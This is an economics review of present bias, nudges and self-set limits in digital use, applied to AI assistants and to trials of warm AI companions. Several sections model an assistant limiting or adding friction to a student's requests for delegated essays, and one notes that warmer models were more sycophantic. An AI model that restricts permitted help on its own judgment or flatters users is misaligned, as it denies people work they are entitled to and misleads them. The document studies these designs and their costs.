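A milder push does more good relative to the harm it causes. At a strength of 2, each unbiased user loses 4 and each biased user gains 4. At a strength of 0.1, each biased user gains 0.39 and each unbiased user loses only 0.01, because she gives up only uses she hardly cared about. O'Donoghue and Rabin base their case for taxing unhealthy food on this asymmetry, and conjecture that even a 20 to 30 per cent tax on potato chips would do little harm to fully rational people. The best tax in their model still depends heavily on how common the bias is. If the later harm to health is valued at twice the price, and half of consumers have a β of 0.9 while the rest have no bias,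 the best tax is 14.9 per cent of the price. If only a fifth have that bias, it drops to 5.6 per cent.

These calculations assume that everyone feels the same push, which is reasonable for a tax but doubtful for a message. *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a warning label on sugary drinks. Inattentive people, who drink too much, may ignore the label for the same reason that they ignore their health. "Health nuts", who were already drinking the right amount, may take it too seriously. In that case average consumption falls, but the health nuts are worse off and the inattentive people are no better off.

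An assistant could produce the same result by reminding students that delegation reduces their practice. If the reminder pushes unbiased students by 2 and has no effect on biased ones, the unbiased students lose 4 each and nobody gains, so the average loss is 2. If only the biased students respond, they gain 4 each, and the average gain is 2. Both reminders cut average use by two pieces of coursework per student, as does the uniform push of 1. So a developer who tracked only total use could not tell whether a reminder helped or harmed students.

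Allcott and colleagues tested real labels in two experiments. In one, people chose between sugary and sugar-free drinks at a range of prices, first without a label and then, except for a control group, with one. To give people a reason to answer honestly, the researchers shipped about a fifth of them a drink they had chosen. The researchers estimated each person's bias from survey questions about nutrition knowledge and self-control. The labels reduced demand for sugary drinks, but more among people with less bias. Graphic warnings reduced demand more than an enlarged nutrition label did, but the researchers estimated that the warnings did less good, partly because people's reactions to them varied more. In the other experiment, on hypothetical car leases, the effect of fuel-economy labels was not clearly related to people's bias.

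Allcott and colleagues estimate that, without a tax, the drink labels raised welfare slightly and the fuel labels lowered it slightly. Where a tax had already corrected the average bias, both kinds of label lowered welfare, because they could then only add variation unrelated to what people needed. The settings were artificial and the measure of bias for drinks rests on strong assumptions, so the figures probably don't carry over to other products. The finding that the labels' effect on welfare depends on who responds to them is likely to be more general.

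### Acting on estimates of individuals

If an assistant knew each user's internality, it could leave the first group alone and push the second by 2. The two groups would gain 0 and 4, an average of 2, which is double the gain from the uniform push. Allcott and Kessler developed an algorithm for deciding which households should get energy reports, and calculated that this targeting would also double the welfare gains.

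An assistant would have only estimates, though. Write V for the variance of the true internality between people and E for the variance of the errors in the estimates, and suppose that the errors average zero and are unrelated to the true values. Since a push gains g² − (f − g)², the average results are

- Uniform push at the average internality: (average g)²
- Individual pushes at the unadjusted estimates: (average g)² + V − E

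Unadjusted individual estimates therefore beat a uniform push only when their error variance, E, is below the true variance between people, V. In the example V is 1. If each estimate is too high or too low by 1, with equal chances, E is also 1 and personalising does no better than treating everybody alike. If the estimates are off by 1.5, E is 2.25 and the average result is 1 + 1 − 2.25 = −0.25, which is worse than not pushing. Allcott and colleagues make the same point about nudges that offset people's bias correctly on average but add noise to individual decisions.

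A better policy is to move each estimate part of the way towards the average. The standard statistical adjustment keeps a fraction V/(V + E) of the estimate's distance from the average. With V and E both 1, that fraction is one half. Users with no internality get estimates of −1 or 1, and those with an internality of 2 get estimates of 1 or 3. After adjustment, estimates of −1, 1 and 3 become pushes of 0, 1 and 2. The four equally likely results are 0, −1, 3 and 4, which average 1.5, halfway between the results of the uniform push and perfect knowledge. As the estimates get noisier, the adjusted pushes converge on the uniform one, so personalising does no harm.

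To make this adjustment, a developer has to learn how large the errors are by checking some estimates against better evidence about the same people. The same reasoning applies to one person on different evenings. If the student's internality varies little from night to night, an assistant that tries to estimate her mood from her messages may do worse than one that treats every evening the same.

### Leaving room for unforeseen needs

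Even a student who knows her own bias perfectly cannot know in September which week she will be ill. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, ask how tightly someone in her position should bind herself. The person in their model divides a fixed budget between now (c) and later (k). When the moment comes, she maximises

θU(c) + βW(k)

U and W measure how much she values each part, and θ is how much she needs the immediate good on this occasion. In advance, she wanted to maximise θU(c) + W(k), with the later part at full weight. She learns θ only when the time comes, and nobody else can observe it. If other people could verify her need, she could write an exception for it into the rule. But an assistant that lifts the student's limit whenever she reports being ill will also lift it whenever she is tempted enough to claim she is.

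If θ were known in advance, the best plan would remove all choice. When θ is uncertain, the best plan depends on how strong the temptation is and how much needs could vary. Amador and colleagues first solve the case where need is either low or high. The plan should leave a choice if β is above the ratio of the low need to the high one, and otherwise should fix a single amount. Suppose β is 0.6. If illness doubles the student's need for help, the ratio is 0.5, and she should leave herself the option of more help when she is ill. If illness raises her need by only half, the ratio is 0.67, and she should allow herself the same amount every week.

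When need can take any value within a range, the best plan always includes a limit. For many distributions of need, the limit is the only rule, and the person chooses freely up to it. Someone with need θ and present bias β makes the same choice as an unbiased person with need θ/β. Suppose that needs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and β is 0.8. A person whose need is 1.2 takes as much as an unbiased person with a need of 1.5 would. That is too much for her, but a rule that stopped her would also stop people whose need really is 1.5. A person whose need is above 1.6 takes more than even a need of 2 could justify. Refusing requests that large removes no useful flexibility, because they are excessive for everyone.

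The best limit is somewhat tighter than that. It starts to bind at the need θ where θ/β equals the average of all needs from θ upwards. Here θ is 1.33, since 1.33/0.8 is 1.67, the average of needs between 1.33 and 2. Stronger temptation lowers this point and tightens the limit.

Amador and colleagues also apply the model to a child who divides her time between schooling and leisure, with a parent who gives schooling more weight than she does. In this case, their result supports a minimum amount of schooling. For the student, the equivalent might be a limit of three delegated essays a term. She could delegate one on the night her friend visits and another when she has flu, without justifying either.

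When a simple limit is the best plan, it involves no "money burning", which in this model means leaving part of the budget unused. Adding friction to the three permitted essays would be this kind of waste. The exceptions arise when needs cluster tightly around a few values. More complicated plans can then do better, and some of them burn money.

The person in the model foresees her temptation and sets the limit herself, which a naive student would not do. O'Donoghue and Rabin propose a scheme that also works for naive people, in which an unhealthy good carries a high tax by default but anyone can buy a cheap licence in advance to be exempt. The equivalent for an assistant would be an extra step before it writes an essay, which users could switch off with one click the day before.

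Suppose the step reduces the payoff from delegating by 2. The student whose friend is coming expects to delegate, so she switches the step off. The naive student leaves it on for the same reason she would never switch a limit on, and when she encounters it tonight, she gives up on delegating. The sophisticated student deliberately leaves it on if it is strong enough to stop her from delegating. If it reduced the payoff by only 1, she would foresee delegating anyway, with a payoff of 1.6 − 1 = +0.6, and would switch it off to avoid the nuisance.

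The scheme fails people who had no chance to choose in advance, such as a student whose friend arrives unannounced. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that the more people miss that chance, the lower the default tax should be. The scheme may also do nothing for someone who underestimates the harm, because she makes the same mistake when choosing a day ahead. A student who chooses on an unusually exhausting day may overestimate how much she will want the assistant's help later and exempt herself unnecessarily.

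### What an assistant would have to know

To calculate whether to hold back, and by how much, an assistant or its developer would need at least six quantities:

1. The internality per use, among the users who would change what they do.
2. The number of uses that a given push prevents.
3. The cost of the push to users who carry on regardless.
4. The variation in the internality between people and between occasions, compared with the error in the assistant's estimates of it.
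5. The range of legitimate needs that might arise and that the assistant cannot verify.
6. What users do instead. If the student takes her essay to a different assistant, she loses the practice anyway.

A developer can measure the second by experiment, and could learn something about the third by asking users what they would pay to avoid the push. The sixth is harder to observe, because the user has left. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky describe the same problem with local soda taxes, which should be somewhat lower where people can shop across the border.

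Even a firm that can plan far ahead may not be able to eliminate the loss from present bias if it doesn't know how strong the bias is. *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Gottlieb and Zhang, 2021) models contracts between firms and naive, present-biased consumers that set how much the consumers spend now and later. As the contracts get longer, the loss from present bias shrinks towards zero, even if the firms don't know how naive their customers are. The loss persists if the firms don't know how strong the bias is, if customers can sign with several firms at once, or if the contract is about effort instead of spending. All three conditions seem likely to hold for a student who does her coursework with whichever assistant is open.

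The internality may also change while the assistant is estimating it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people form their preferences partly through using AI systems, so a system cannot treat them as a fixed target. If the student gets into the habit of delegating her essays, an estimate made in the autumn may be wrong by the spring.

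## Measurements of self-control problems in digital use

The calculations so far used invented internalities. Measuring real ones requires observing the gap between what people do and what they would have chosen in advance, which economists call a self-control problem. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured this gap for phone apps in *Digital Addiction* (2021). They paid some people to use the apps less, gave some a tool for limiting their own use, and asked everyone to predict how much they would use the apps.

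### The Digital Addiction experiment

The researchers recruited American adults in spring 2020 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phone use. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded every five seconds which app was open. The analysis covers 1,933 people and their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Allcott and colleagues call this social media use, although browsers serve other purposes too. At the start, participants averaged 153 minutes a day on these apps, out of 333 minutes on their phones. When asked about their phone use in general, 42 per cent said it was the right amount. Nearly all the others said it was too much, and would ideally have cut it by about a third.

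A random quarter of participants received a bonus of $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the six apps in weeks 7 to 9. They learned of the bonus three weeks before it began. The table shows how much less they used the apps than people without the bonus.

| Weeks | Stage | Reduction in daily use |
|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | Bonus announced | 5 minutes |
| 7–9 | Bonus in force | 56 minutes (39%) |
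| 10–12 | Bonus over | 19 minutes |
| 13–15 | Bonus over | 12 minutes |

People kept using the apps less for weeks after the payments stopped, as habit formation predicts. Their own forecasts of this lasting effect were close to what happened, yet they hardly acted on this knowledge. Someone who will earn money for low use from week 7 has a reason to start cutting back in week 4, because a weaker habit makes the bonus easier to earn. The researchers calculated that people who took full account of this would have cut their use by about 16 minutes a day before the bonus began, but in the second half of that period participants cut it by 2 minutes a day.

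To measure self-control problems, the researchers used a separate randomisation to give 60 per cent of participants a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, but when time ran out, some participants could extend the limit at once, some had to wait up to 20 minutes, and some could not extend it at all. Although participants earned nothing by setting limits, 89 per cent set limits tight enough to restrict their earlier level of use, and 78 per cent still had such limits in the last three weeks of the study.

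The tool reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day on average over 12 weeks, or 16 per cent, and by 19 minutes in the final week. People spent about half of the time saved on other apps on the same phone, so the tool freed up less than 22 minutes a day.

Both the bonus and the limits improved a combined index of survey answers about addiction and well-being. The improvement was two to three times as large among people who, at the start, had shown more interest in restricting their use or had scored higher for addiction. The warning labels on sugary drinks did the opposite, affecting less biased people most. Limits that people set for themselves seem to target those with self-control problems better than a message that everybody sees. The bonus improved well-being alone by only 0.09 standard deviations, mainly through better concentration, and the limits improved it by a statistically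 insignificant 0.04.

Finally, people with neither the bonus nor the limits predicted their use over the following three weeks. They underestimated it by 6 minutes a day, or 4 per cent, although the researchers had just told them their recent average and rewarded accurate predictions.

### How the model reaches 31 per cent

In the model, each hour of use has an extra pull at the moment of choice that the person would not have counted in advance. Allcott and colleagues call this pull temptation and measure it in dollars per hour. It has the same role as the 5.6 that the student leaves out when she delegates her essay. They get from the experiment to the share of use caused by self-control problems in three steps:

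1. The bonus shows how people respond to a price. A price of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day, so a price of about $2.68 would reduce it by an hour.
2. The limit tool reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in its first three weeks. The price that would have had the same effect is 2.68 × 24.3/60 = $1.09 an hour. If the tool removes all temptation, this is the size of the temptation.
3. The rate at which the bonus effect faded shows how strong the habit is. An extra minute a day for three weeks adds 0.34 minutes a day in the next three weeks, 0.10 in the three after that, and 0.49 in total. Those minutes feed the habit in turn, so a lasting change of one minute grows to 1/(1 − 0.49), or about 1.96 minutes. Removing temptation permanently would therefore reduce use by 24.3 × 1.96, or about 48 minutes, which is 31 per cent of 153.

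About half of the 31 per cent is a change the researchers observed, and the other half is a projection of how habits would amplify it. Without the third step, the figure would be 16 per cent.

The projection assumes that demand follows a straight line, that habits fade at a constant rate, and that habits respond to limits as they do to payments. The last assumption fits the data poorly. If it held, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues note this mismatch and suggest that motivation to use the limits may have worn off.

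Other assumptions probably make the figure too low. People often extended their limits, so the tool cannot have removed all temptation, and most of the researchers' alternative methods give larger estimates. Weighting the sample to resemble American adults also raises the figure. But the surveys helped participants set limits that matched their stated ideal, and the researchers suspect that the tool would have had less effect without that help. The experiment also took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when 88 per cent of participants said they were using their phones more. The 16 per cent figure is fairly reliable for these volunteers, while 31 per cent is a reasonable but much less certain estimate of the long-run share.

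Even when a large share of use is unwanted, the loss can be small. The excess minutes range from nearly as valuable as the alternative to worth $1.09 an hour less, so the average loss is about half that amount. For 24.3 excess minutes a day, the loss is 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks. Participants in the limit group were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which is close to this estimate. The calculation leaves out any effects that build up over months, such as better concentration or lost contact with friends.

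In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief published six years after the experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put more weight on the differences between people. Self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22 per cent of participants (26 per cent in the original paper) and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. They conclude that tools that let people choose how much help they get suit the problem better than uniform restrictions. They suggest requiring platforms to prompt users to set limits, or to start with a default limit that users can change or switch off. They also warn that the experiment predates much of the growth of short video, which may have changed the kind and amount of overuse.

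The brief also describes ongoing work on the delays before participants could extend a limit. If temptation fades quickly, a two-minute wait may be enough, because people are less tempted when they are deciding about use two minutes later.

### Short videos and small units of commitment

*Just One More Clip* (Bao, 2025) studies the duration of temptation. In its model, a viewer is tempted by whatever she could watch in the next few minutes but judges anything later at its true value. Suppose that each minute of video is worth −2 to her compared with doing something else, and that temptation adds 3 to each of the next two minutes. With one-minute clips, the next two clips look worth +1 each and all later ones −2, so she plans to watch two and stop. After each clip she makes the same calculation and again plans to stop after two more, so she keeps watching and loses 2 on every minute.

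If the clips last four minutes, the viewer has to judge all four minutes together. The next clip is worth 4 × (−2) + 2 × 3 = −2 to her, so she doesn't start it. Short clips do harm in this model because each decision commits the viewer only to minutes that tempt her. Bao compares short clips to single cigarettes, which American law bars shops from selling.

Bao studied 11,512 American viewers of the most popular series on a phone app that sells short dramas. The series has 80 one-minute episodes. The first nine are free, and after that viewers buy tokens to unlock episodes one at a time. The smallest package costs $4.99 and unlocks about seven and a half episodes, while the largest costs $29.99 and unlocks all of them. A viewer who bought only the smallest package would need ten of them, costing about $50, to finish the series, so buying one suggests that she plans to stop soon. Bao uses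 purchases to infer viewers' plans in this way. He estimates that viewers who bought any tokens meant to watch for 28 minutes but watched for 51, or 82 per cent more, and overspent by an average of $5.51. These figures cover only the viewers who paid, who were fewer than a quarter of the total.

A sensible viewer might also buy a small package first to see whether she likes the series. Bao (2026), in newer slides for *Just One More Clip*, tests this by calculating how much people would have saved by buying a larger package instead of their first $4.99 one in each stretch of ten episodes. Up to episode 40, they would have lost money on average by switching, so caution was reasonable. Between episodes 40 and 70, when viewers knew the series well, the $9.99 package would have saved them between $0.20 and $2.62. This is better evidence of a self-control problem than the 82 per cent figure, but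 it rests on only 254 purchases and most of the savings are small.

In the 2025 version, the estimated duration of temptation averaged 6.6 minutes, with wide variation between people. The newest abstract, which appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026), gives 11.2 minutes. Both figures are much longer than an episode and much shorter than the series, as the mechanism requires. The estimated effect on the average viewer changed from a gain of $0.21 from the series in 2025 to a loss of $0.25 in the 2026 slides, where the model also lets viewers learn how much they like the series.

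Episode length explains only part of viewers' loss from temptation. In the 2025 model, lengthening episodes from one minute to seven recovers 17 per cent of that loss. Bao also applies the estimates to TikTok and puts the total loss from temptation there at $10.2 billion a month. That calculation, which he describes in his slides as a "fun exercise", assumes that people who scroll through TikTok are tempted as strongly, and for as long, as people who watch this drama.

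The viewers in this study seem to have far less foresight than the participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment, who misjudged their use by only 4 per cent, but the two numbers measure different things. Allcott and colleagues asked people to predict their use, and a sophisticated person can correctly predict that she will do more than she wants. Bao infers what people planned and assumes that they are naive, so he counts all viewing beyond the plan as a surprise to them. Experience probably matters too, because people who have used Facebook for years know roughly how long they spend on it, while a viewer who has just discovered a series has no such record. Someone new to an AI assistant may be more like the viewer of a new series.

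### Estimates of beta from the laboratory

Neither study estimates β. Most estimates come from experiments in which people divide something between an earlier and a later date. Researchers infer present bias from how the division changes when the earlier date is today.

Many of these experiments used money, which is a poor test, because someone who receives $20 today doesn't have to spend it today. *Working Over Time*, a 2013 working paper by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger that was published in a journal in 2015, used tedious work instead. Over several weeks, students at Berkeley transcribed blurry Greek letters and completed rows in the game Tetris. In week 1 they divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3, at various exchange rates that set how many tasks in week 3 replaced one in week 2. In week 2 they divided the tasks again, without seeing their earlier answers. The researchers then carried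 out one of the decisions at random, which gave students a reason to take each one seriously. All the pay came in week 7, so the students' choices changed the timing of their work but not of their pay.

Students assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2 when they chose in advance and 24.1 when the day came, a drop of 9 per cent. This corresponds to a β of 0.89. In a parallel experiment with cash, the same students had a β of 0.97. A student's present bias about money was almost unrelated to their present bias about work. While 56 per cent of students were present-biased about work, 29 per cent took on more tasks when the day came than they had chosen in advance.

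*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019; journal version 2021) combined 220 estimates from 28 articles that used this kind of experiment. About 77 per cent of the estimates were below 1. The average was 0.95, and the bias was much stronger for effort than for money.

Imai and colleagues also checked whether researchers had selectively reported results that showed present bias. Without such selection, small, imprecise studies should find the same β on average as large, precise ones, but the imprecise studies tended to find stronger bias. They tried three corrections, which gave quite different results for effort.

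| Method | β for money | β for effort |
|---|---|---|
| Average that allows for differences between studies | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Average weighted by precision | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Corrected by projecting to a perfectly precise study | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Corrected by estimating which results go unpublished | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Corrected by relying on the most precise studies | 0.99 | 0.93 |

They conclude that selective reporting is modest and that β for effort is between 0.90 and 0.93. Only one correction makes present bias disappear, but it is hard to dismiss because the effort figures rest on just 24 estimates from nine studies.

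The essay example used a β of 0.6. With a β of 0.89, the student would value delegating at 10 − 0.89 × 14, or about −2.5, so she would write the essay tonight as planned. She would change her mind only if the free evening were worth between 12.5 and 14 to her, and the internality would be 1.5 instead of 5.6. If β for effort is about 0.9, a developer should expect present bias to change only fairly close decisions and should look for another explanation when delegating leaves someone much worse off.

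Laboratory values could be too close to 1, though. Participants in these experiments usually make many choices of which only one counts, so any single choice will probably have no consequences. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and found far greater present bias when the consequence of a choice was certain. The consequence is also certain when a student asks an assistant for an essay.

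The laboratory evidence also suggests that the "present" is short. In the studies that paid money, Imai and colleagues find more present bias when the immediate payment came before the end of the session than when it came later the same day. They also mention an experiment by Augenblick in which a delay of a few hours substantially reduced present bias. These results fit with Bao's estimate in minutes. An experiment that treats all of today as the present may fail to capture much of the bias.

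### Doubts about demand for limits

Both *Digital Addiction* and *Working Over Time* treat people's willingness to restrict themselves as evidence of self-control problems. However, few people ask for limits outside experiments, a pattern Laibson calls the "commitment puzzle". For example, only 5 per cent of the people who joined the *Digital Addiction* study were already using an app to limit their phone use (the researchers excluded them), yet most of the others used one eagerly when offered it.

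Allcott and colleagues offer several explanations for why more people don't use commercial tools to limit their screen time. The tools may be too easy to get around, people may not know about them, or the experiment may have attracted people who wanted limits. The wasted time may also be worth little, which their own figures support. If overuse costs someone 22 cents a day, she has little reason to search for a product that prevents it, and this would mostly explain the low demand.

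Augenblick and colleagues found even weaker demand for commitment. In week 4 they offered students a commitment device that made it much more likely that the advance plan would count instead of the later revision. When the device was free, 59 per cent took it. Take-up fell to 9 per cent when it cost 25 cents and rose to 90 per cent when refusing it cost 25 cents. Most students apparently valued commitment at less than 25 cents.

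Carrera and colleagues raised a more basic doubt in 2022 with a study of contracts that commit people to exercise. They showed that people may accept a commitment to please the researchers, or because they choose carelessly, without believing that they have a self-control problem. Careless choice matters most when a commitment device is free. In *Working Over Time*, 47 of the 80 students (59 per cent) chose commitment. If each student had tossed a coin, at least 47 would have chosen it about 7 per cent of the time, so the 59 per cent alone is weak evidence.

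The 47 students who chose commitment had put off work in the earlier weeks, while those who declined had mostly kept to their plans. This pattern supports the self-control explanation. Random choice would not produce it, and a wish to please would produce it only if the students who put off work were also more eager to please.

Allcott and colleagues give three replies in defence of their study. Their participants set limits repeatedly and kept them for 12 weeks, whereas Carrera and colleagues looked at a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. The participants who used the limits most also scored higher for addiction and most wanted to cut down. Finally, Allcott and colleagues get even larger estimates from a method that Carrera and colleagues prefer, asking people how much the bonus is worth to them. Someone without a self-control problem should accept a fixed payment somewhat smaller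 than what she expects to earn from the bonus, because earning it means giving up use that she enjoys. Someone who insists on more must want the incentive to cut down. When choosing between the bonus and a fixed payment, 24 per cent of participants said they wanted an incentive to use their phones less even if it paid less.

These replies are fairly convincing evidence that the problem exists, but weaker evidence of its size. Participants knew that an app was recording their use, and some may have kept their limits for that reason, which would overstate the problem. Demand for limits is at least as likely to understate it, because people who don't foresee their self-control problems are unlikely to ask for limits. The researchers estimate that even these participants, who knew their own average use, failed to foresee about a quarter of their temptation.

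People can also break their plans without being present-biased. In an experiment on effort by Gibson and co-authors, present bias alone could not explain why people departed from their plans, and the results were consistent with over-optimistic beliefs about the future. Someone who expects things to go well sees no need for a limit. The researchers suggest that personalised information about past choices could reduce procrastination. An assistant that remembers how a user's last three essays went could easily supply that information.

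### What carries over to AI assistants

The share of social media use caused by self-control problems is a poor guide to the share for an assistant. The 16 and 31 per cent figures are shares of time on apps with endless feeds, while the student's internality comes from one short request. Even on video platforms, people want to change more than how long they watch. In *SwitchTube* (2026), a test of a commitment tool for YouTube, about a third of participants' goals were to watch less, but about half were to watch different things, such as more educational videos and fewer comedies. Someone who wants an assistant to quiz her more and write for her less also wants to change the kind of use, and a limit on total time would not help her do that.

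The idea of small units of commitment fits some conversations well, such as chatting for company, where a person decides on one message at a time and each message is a smaller commitment than even a one-minute clip. Delegation can instead involve one large decision. A student who asks for a whole essay has to weigh the whole loss of practice at once. But if she asks for a better opening sentence, then the next paragraph, then a conclusion, she may never weigh the total loss, although she ends up with the same essay.

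Short delays probably carry over to chatting better than to delegating. If the urge to send another message lasts about ten minutes, a break of that length gives the person a chance to decide without it. A student who delegates her work to get a free evening still has the same evening to gain ten minutes later, so the delay deters her only by being a nuisance.

The experiments on effort come closest to the student's choice, because she too is deciding whether to do tedious work today. But participants who postponed their Greek transcription knew exactly how much work they would face a week later, while the consequences of missed practice are vaguer and further away. She could therefore be making a larger error than a β of 0.9 implies, by misjudging those consequences as well as discounting them.

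Researchers could measure β for delegation by adapting the design of Augenblick and colleagues. A week ahead, students would choose which upcoming assignments to do unaided. On the day, they would choose again, and a random draw would decide which choice counted. Doing an assignment unaided would excuse them from a stated amount of work the following week, and the researchers would vary that amount. If the reduction in later work influenced students' choices less on the day than it had a week earlier, the difference would give an estimate of β. Some students would change their minds for good reasons, so the researchers would also have to count changes in the opposite direction and ask students what had happened.

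The *Digital Addiction* design would work for repeated use of AI assistants. Suppose that people delegate ten tasks a month, that a temporary payment of $1 for each task they do themselves reduces this to six, and that a limit they set a day ahead reduces it to eight. The limit has half the effect of the payment, so temptation is worth 50 cents a task and accounts for at least a fifth of delegation, before any allowance for habit. People would need to choose which kinds of task the limit covers, because a cap on all use would also block help they want. Researchers would need to record use of every assistant on every device, since people in the original experiment moved about half of the time they saved to other apps. Some trials take the assistant away altogether, which measures how using it affects people but not whether they would have chosen to use it less.

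## Trials of AI companionship and of giving up AI

Trials that give people an AI companion for a month or take an assistant away are both recent. Participants were not asked to choose in advance how much they wanted to use AI, so these trials don't measure present bias directly. They can show whether using AI causes later harm that a present-biased person might neglect, and whether it makes people want to use AI more.

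### A month with a relationship-seeking model

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested how people respond to a model that acts like a friend. They used a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour in one direction. Adding the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta, made the model more humorous and personal, and more willing to express emotions or claim experiences of its own. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They set the dose by multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, which gave two cold versions, an unaltered one and two warm ones. A written instruction to be friendly would have been less reliable, because users can talk a model out of it. In simulated conversations, the steered model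 kept its manner even when the user asked it to change.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who talked to one randomly assigned version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional topics and half debated UK policy. For half of the participants, the model also had a memory of earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions roughly a month later. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones in the main trial, on scales from 0 to 100.

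| Measure | Average lead of the warm versions | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Lead shrank from 11 to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | Lead did not change significantly |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 | Fell overall, and faster with warmer versions |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose overall, and faster with warmer versions |
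| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

The warm versions' lead in engagingness shrank as their ratings fell by 0.17 points a session and those of the cold versions rose by 0.19. If both trends had continued at the same rate, the remaining 4-point lead would have disappeared after about 11 more sessions, but the trial was too short to test this.

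A developer who asked people to rate a single conversation would therefore overestimate how much they would prefer the warm model a month later. Kirk and colleagues note that developers typically collect ratings this way when they train models. The developer would make this mistake even if no user had a self-control problem, because people can tire of something without regretting trying it.

Engagingness and attachment peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5 and were lower for the warmest version. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale, the median model from 2025 scored about 0.28, and the trend was upwards. Warmer versions were also more sycophantic, so the trial cannot separate the appeal of warmth from the appeal of agreement.

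People felt slightly better after talking to a warm version than to a cold one, but this advantage faded over the month. On a combined measure of wellbeing, anxiety and depression, the difference between the two versions was 0.00 ± 0.05 standard deviations. There was also no significant difference in loneliness or social connection.

### "Wanting", "liking" and present bias

Addiction researchers distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but a gambler, for example, can feel a growing urge to play while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the model. Their main measure of wanting was agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

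Participants came to want the warm versions more while liking them less. The early excitement of a human friendship also fades, but Kirk and colleagues argue that a healthy attachment deepens as the relationship delivers benefits. Participants instead felt less understood as the weeks passed.

The rise in sadness is harder to interpret because it came mostly in the last week. Participants who finished their conversations in week 1 knew they would resume on Monday, but in week 4 they were about to lose the model. They may have felt sadder for that reason, even if their desire to use it had not grown. This alone would not explain why sadness rose faster with the warmer versions, unless people who already felt more attached reacted more strongly to the real ending.

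At the end of the trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a last conversation to say goodbye. Pay was fixed, so participants earned nothing extra for the time it took, yet 44 per cent chose to say goodbye. The odds were about twice as high as among people who had only one session. However, the researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random, and warm and cold versions drew similar numbers of goodbyes on average. The test is therefore better evidence that repeated contact causes attachment than that warmth does.

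Kirk and colleagues also classified participants by whether their wanting and liking rose or fell over time. Wanting rose while liking fell for 23.0 per cent, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. Together with the reported odds ratio, this implies rates of about 25 per cent with warm versions and 21 per cent with cold ones, so most people who showed the pattern with a warm version would probably have shown it with a cold one too. Warmth and personal topics together had a larger effect, with one extra person in 11 showing the pattern compared with a cold model that debated policy.

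The pattern resembles present bias in that a person's urge to continue no longer depends on how much she gets out of it, and the gratification is immediate with no later benefit. But present bias is visible when people depart from their plans, and these participants did not choose how much to chat, because the sessions were part of a paid study. To detect present bias, the researchers could have asked people each Sunday how many conversations they wanted that week, then let them have more or fewer.

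The answers about future companionship are ambiguous for a similar reason. The scale ran from "I will never do this" to "I will certainly do this", so people were predicting their behaviour, and a sophisticated person could predict more use without wanting it. If the answers do express what people want, then the warm versions changed their long-run preferences, since people answered in advance, when nothing was immediate. That would be a change of taste or the start of a habit.

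An internality also requires a later downside that the person underweights. The trial found none for warmth except the time spent, which was only a few minutes a day.

The results for personal conversations come closer to showing an internality. At first, people who discussed personal topics liked the model 3.9 points more than those who debated policy. After a month, their emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations worse than the policy group's. Compared with people who had a single session, the policy group had improved and the personal group had stayed the same, so the personal group may have missed a benefit rather than been directly harmed. The comparison with single-session participants was not randomised, and the researchers did not ask whether participants had foreseen the difference. The trial is therefore much better evidence of growing attachment, and perhaps of a change of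 taste, than of an internality.

### Heavier use and loneliness

An earlier trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI can help answer the same question because it let people decide how long to talk. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

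People who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher for emotional dependence and problematic use. Chatting may have displaced time with friends, or people may have chatted more because they were lonely. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but this does not account for later events, such as a break-up in the second week. Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month, but the study had no group without a chatbot for comparison, and the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could be responsible.

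In the randomised part of the trial, people with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, about 42 per cent longer than the 4.4 minutes for people with text. Yet at a given amount of use, the voice group was less emotionally dependent. A design that raises engagement therefore need not raise dependence by the same amount, or at all. However, this comparison may make the voice look better than it is, because holding time constant leaves out any harm the voice does by keeping people talking for longer.

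The earlier trial's finding that an engaging voice reduced dependence does not necessarily contradict Kirk and colleagues' finding that warmth increased attachment, because only Kirk and colleagues compared a warm chatbot with a cold one. In the earlier trial, about 47 per cent of the text chatbot's messages were empathetic, against 43 per cent for the engaging voice and 29 per cent for the neutral one.

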